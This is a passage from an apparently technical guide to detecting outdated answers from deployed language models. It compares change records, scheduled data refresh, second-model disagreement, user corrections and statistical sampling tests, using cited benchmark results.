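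Change records are hardest to match to a question that doesn't mention the changed fact. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office from Wikidata, all between February and June 2026. The researchers wrote questions to which one of these people used to be an obvious answer. One question asked which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on the "15-minute city". An assistant that suggests Hidalgo, the former mayor of Paris, gives a stale answer, although the question mentions neither her nor the city.

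A monitor could catch this case if it matched change records to answers rather than to the wording of questions. The language model that graded the benchmark checked whether each answer recommended the outdated person, and its grades matched a human grader's on 99.5 percent of 200 answers about deaths and 98.5 percent of 200 about offices. This is encouraging for operators, because a change record gives them the name to look for.

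Some effects are too indirect for name matching to catch. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a drought that drives animals away from a safari reserve. The reserve is no longer a good recommendation, even though it stays open and its database entry doesn't change.

For the medicines assistant, a regulator would name the painkiller in a notice, and the operator could find the affected answers the same day. Such notices are probably the best signal for rare, important changes, provided the operator follows the right feed.

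### Refreshing stored facts on a schedule

An assistant that answers from stored copies of facts can refresh them at fixed intervals instead of waiting to be told that a fact has changed. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested this on a simulated company whose software licences, prices and contracts changed from day to day, with every change recorded in a ledger. It counted a wrong answer as a freshness error only if the answer had been correct when the system last fetched the data.

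| Freshness errors in 180 answers | Copy built 1 day earlier | Copy built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refresh off | 7 | 45 |

With scheduled refresh, the age of the original copy made no clear difference, and a separate run at 14 days also had 4 errors. Data refreshed daily is at most about a day old, no matter when the system was first built.

The risk of an outdated answer depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate at which the fact changes. At 28 days, all four errors with scheduled refresh involved prices, which the system refreshed weekly. Contract terms had a 30-day interval but caused no errors in that run because they rarely changed. Without refresh, facts that the system normally updated daily accounted for 25 of the 45 errors.

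If an answer changes at rate λ and the operator refreshes it every T years, the chance that it is stale at a random moment is roughly λT/2, as long as λT is small. For a half-life of four years and a weekly refresh, this is 0.17 percent. If a model instead answers from memory one year after its cutoff, 15.9 percent of its answers on the same topic are expected to be stale. The comparison assumes that the source used for the refresh is up to date.

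The experiment used synthetic data and one model, so its error counts don't predict error rates in real companies. It also showed that a count of expired entries can mislead. The count was zero both with scheduled refresh, when nothing had expired, and without it, when the system never checked. Singh and colleagues recommend logging when each item was last refreshed.

### Disagreement with a newer answer

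Another approach is to answer the same question twice, once from the model's memory and once with newer information, and flag any difference. The newer information can come from current documents or from a model with a later cutoff.

A difference has at least three explanations. The fact may have changed, the document may be outdated or wrong, or the model may have made up its unaided answer. Ahmed and colleagues showed how easily an outdated document can overturn a correct answer. Data from Elbadry and colleagues show that made-up answers can be an even larger source of differences. A perfect source would have differed from 17,365 of the answers they categorised. Only 2,753 of these (16 percent) named a former holder of the post, and 396 (2 percent) had expired after the model's cutoff. Larger models recall more facts correctly, so stale answers should account for a greater share of their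 differences.

To find the cause, the operator needs the fact's history. If the unaided answer is still correct, the document is at fault.

Without that history, it is unclear which side to trust. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model was right 47 percent of the time when its memory conflicted with retrieved passages. For facts that change, a newer and authoritative document is usually more reliable, and the paper recommends a prior of at least 0.9 in its favour.

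Phukan and colleagues come closest to measuring a detection rate. With a shared search tool and high reasoning effort, all eight models recognised at least 99.5 percent of departures from office when asked directly whether the person still held office. When the question was indirect, they avoided recommending the former holder in only 84 to 94 percent of cases. An operator should therefore ask directly about each fact that an answer relies on, instead of repeating the user's question. But every question in the benchmark concerned a real change, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

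The check can also miss a change because the supposedly current answer is old too. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found that models with web search often answer from the previews in the search results without opening the pages, and that these answers are more often outdated.

A successful fetch in the log doesn't prove that the answer is current. In tests for *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a changed page but still quoted the old version in about 60 percent of follow-up questions. Anthropic's service never did. OpenAI's service may answer from a stored copy and use the fetch only to update that copy for the next question.

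A second model can replace the documents. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising a second model finds the first model's answer:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the second model gives to token t. Assuming "Wolf" is a single token, the score is 1.03 if the second model has the same old information and gives "Wolf" a probability of 0.97, which signals agreement. If it has learned about Shapiro and gives "Wolf" a probability of 0.02, the score is 50. Two models with the same old information tend to confirm each other's stale answers. If each names Wolf 97 percent of the time, both name him 94 percent of the time.

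On the MMLU exam, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The choice of second model can greatly affect the result. On trivia questions without supporting text, the score's AUROC for a small Llama model's answers was 0.94 with a larger Llama as the second model but 0.74 with Qwen. The small model's own entropy reached 0.84. Gorbett and Jana didn't test changed facts, where the second model's training cutoff should matter most.

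Even a model with a later cutoff can't reveal changes after that cutoff, and it may disagree with the older model for reasons unrelated to time. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that seven models gave to the same texts and found that models with similar cutoffs didn't agree more closely. An operator could first measure how often two models disagree about facts from before both cutoffs. If they disagree on 18 percent of those facts but on 30 percent of facts from between the cutoffs, newer information may explain the extra 12 points, but the operator still wouldn't know which disagreements it explains.

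### User corrections

Users who know the new answer may object to the old one. An operator can collect these objections, extract the values users propose, and look up any value that several users agree on. This takes little work, and each correction identifies a specific answer to check.

Many users give feedback. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), a researcher read 223 chats and found feedback in 77 of them. In 18 cases, the user pointed out an error and corrected it, and in 13 the user pointed out an error without correcting it.

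But most complaints have little to do with facts. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), users flagged errors in 39 percent of longer sessions with AI agents. About 7,000 of the flagged errors concerned lost context, while only 316 concerned hallucinations. Neither study counted outdated answers separately.

For the medicines assistant, two extra objections a week were hard to notice among the usual 20. Counting objections by topic helps somewhat. The painkiller questions would normally lead to about one objection a week, and about three after the limit changes. If objections arrive independently, an alarm set at four objections a week would go off in 35 percent of weeks after the change and 2 percent of weeks before it.

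Some users are unlikely to object to a wrong answer. In an experiment for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong. Inexperienced users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) often gave up on a conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback. Users' knowledge can also be out of date, so a patient who remembers the old dose limit may wrongly correct an answer that gives the new one.

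### Checking a sample by hand

People who look up the current answers can measure the error rate directly. In *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023), human graders checked the facts behind a sample of questions to a virtual assistant, weighted toward popular facts. The stale facts were often about a person's height, age or net worth, or a place's population. Even expert graders need current sources, because a pharmacist who hasn't heard about a new dose limit would mark the old one as correct.

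In the invented medicines example, the new limit raises errors from 8 to 12 percent. Suppose the operator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation gives the number of randomly chosen answers to check:

n = [(1.645 √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.842 √(0.12 × 0.88)) / (0.12 − 0.08)]² ≈ 324

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. The square roots measure how much individual answers vary before and after the change. The formula assumes a practically unlimited stream of answers, but if the operator samples from one week's 1,000 answers, about 245 are enough.

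*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical AI needs tests like this, with stated error rates. It cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. The proposal covers diagnostic and other predictive models, but the same arithmetic applies to language models.

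Dolin and colleagues also let the operator set a tolerance, a drop in performance too small to matter. Setting a tolerance can greatly increase the number of labels needed. If the operator tolerates error rates up to 10 percent, distinguishing 12 percent from 10 takes about 1,471 labeled answers.

Checking a single topic can be much cheaper. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 weekly questions concern dose limits and include all 40 affected ones. Errors in this topic rise from 8 to 48 percent. The operator checks eight of these answers each week and raises an alarm if at least three are wrong. With error rate p, the probability of an alarm is

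1 − [(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ + 28p²(1 − p)⁶]

The terms in square brackets are the probabilities of zero, one and two errors. The result is 2.1 percent for p = 0.08 and 83 percent for p = 0.48. Testing eight answers from the right topic therefore gives slightly more power than testing 324 random ones, with fewer false alarms.

The operator must choose the right topic, however. If the eight answers concern side effects instead, the error rate is still 8 percent and the alarm has only a 2.1 percent chance of firing. Checking eight answers in each of ten equally large topics would cover everything, but would raise at least one false alarm in 19 percent of weeks. Checking twelve answers per topic and setting the alarm at five errors lowers that figure to 1.6 percent, with a 77 percent chance of detecting the change. This takes 120 checks a week, still far fewer than 324, but it works only if the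 new errors are concentrated in one topic.

The expected stale share would give dose limits a low priority, so a regulator's notice would be a better guide to the right topic.

Repeating a test every week also accumulates false alarms. Sequential tests solve this by allowing the operator to look at the result after every answer. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a test that bets imaginary money on a change. After each observation, its capital M becomes

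M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr)

For checked answers, r is 0.92 if the answer is wrong and −0.08 if it is correct, so r averages zero when the error rate is 8 percent. The number λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 5.43, a wrong answer multiplies the money at stake by 6 and a correct one by 0.57.

If the alarm fires when M reaches 1,000, the operator will check at least 1,000 answers on average before a false alarm, which takes more than two years at eight a week. The fixed rule of three errors in eight would cause a false alarm about every 47 weeks. If M is 0 when dose limits change, and the answers then alternate between correct and wrong, the sequential alarm fires at the tenth answer, in the second week.

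Zhou and colleagues designed their test for text and images, where the average before a change is unknown. They estimate that average from a calibration set, and in their experiments as few as 30 examples were enough to control false alarms. To detect outdated facts, the test still needs checked answers or another outside source.

### Comparing the signals

Outside signals can register changes that leave the log untouched, but most of their alarms still need someone to confirm them.

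| Signal | Does it detect the change? | Does it identify the stale answer? | Does it need labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | No | Weakly | No |
| Question monitors | Only if the questions change too | No | No |
| Probes | No | They estimate the risk | For training |
| Expected stale share | No | No, only topics at risk | No |
| Change records | Yes, if the feed covers it | Yes, if the matching works | No |
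| Answer from current documents | Yes, if the documents are current | Yes, with false alarms | Only to confirm |
| Model with a later cutoff | Only changes before its cutoff | Yes, with many false alarms | Only to confirm |
| User corrections | If users know and object | Yes, with false alarms | Only to confirm |
| Random checked sample | Yes, if errors rise enough | Only among checked answers | Yes, often hundreds |
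| Checked sample from one topic | Yes, if the topic is right | Only among checked answers | Yes, perhaps eight a week |
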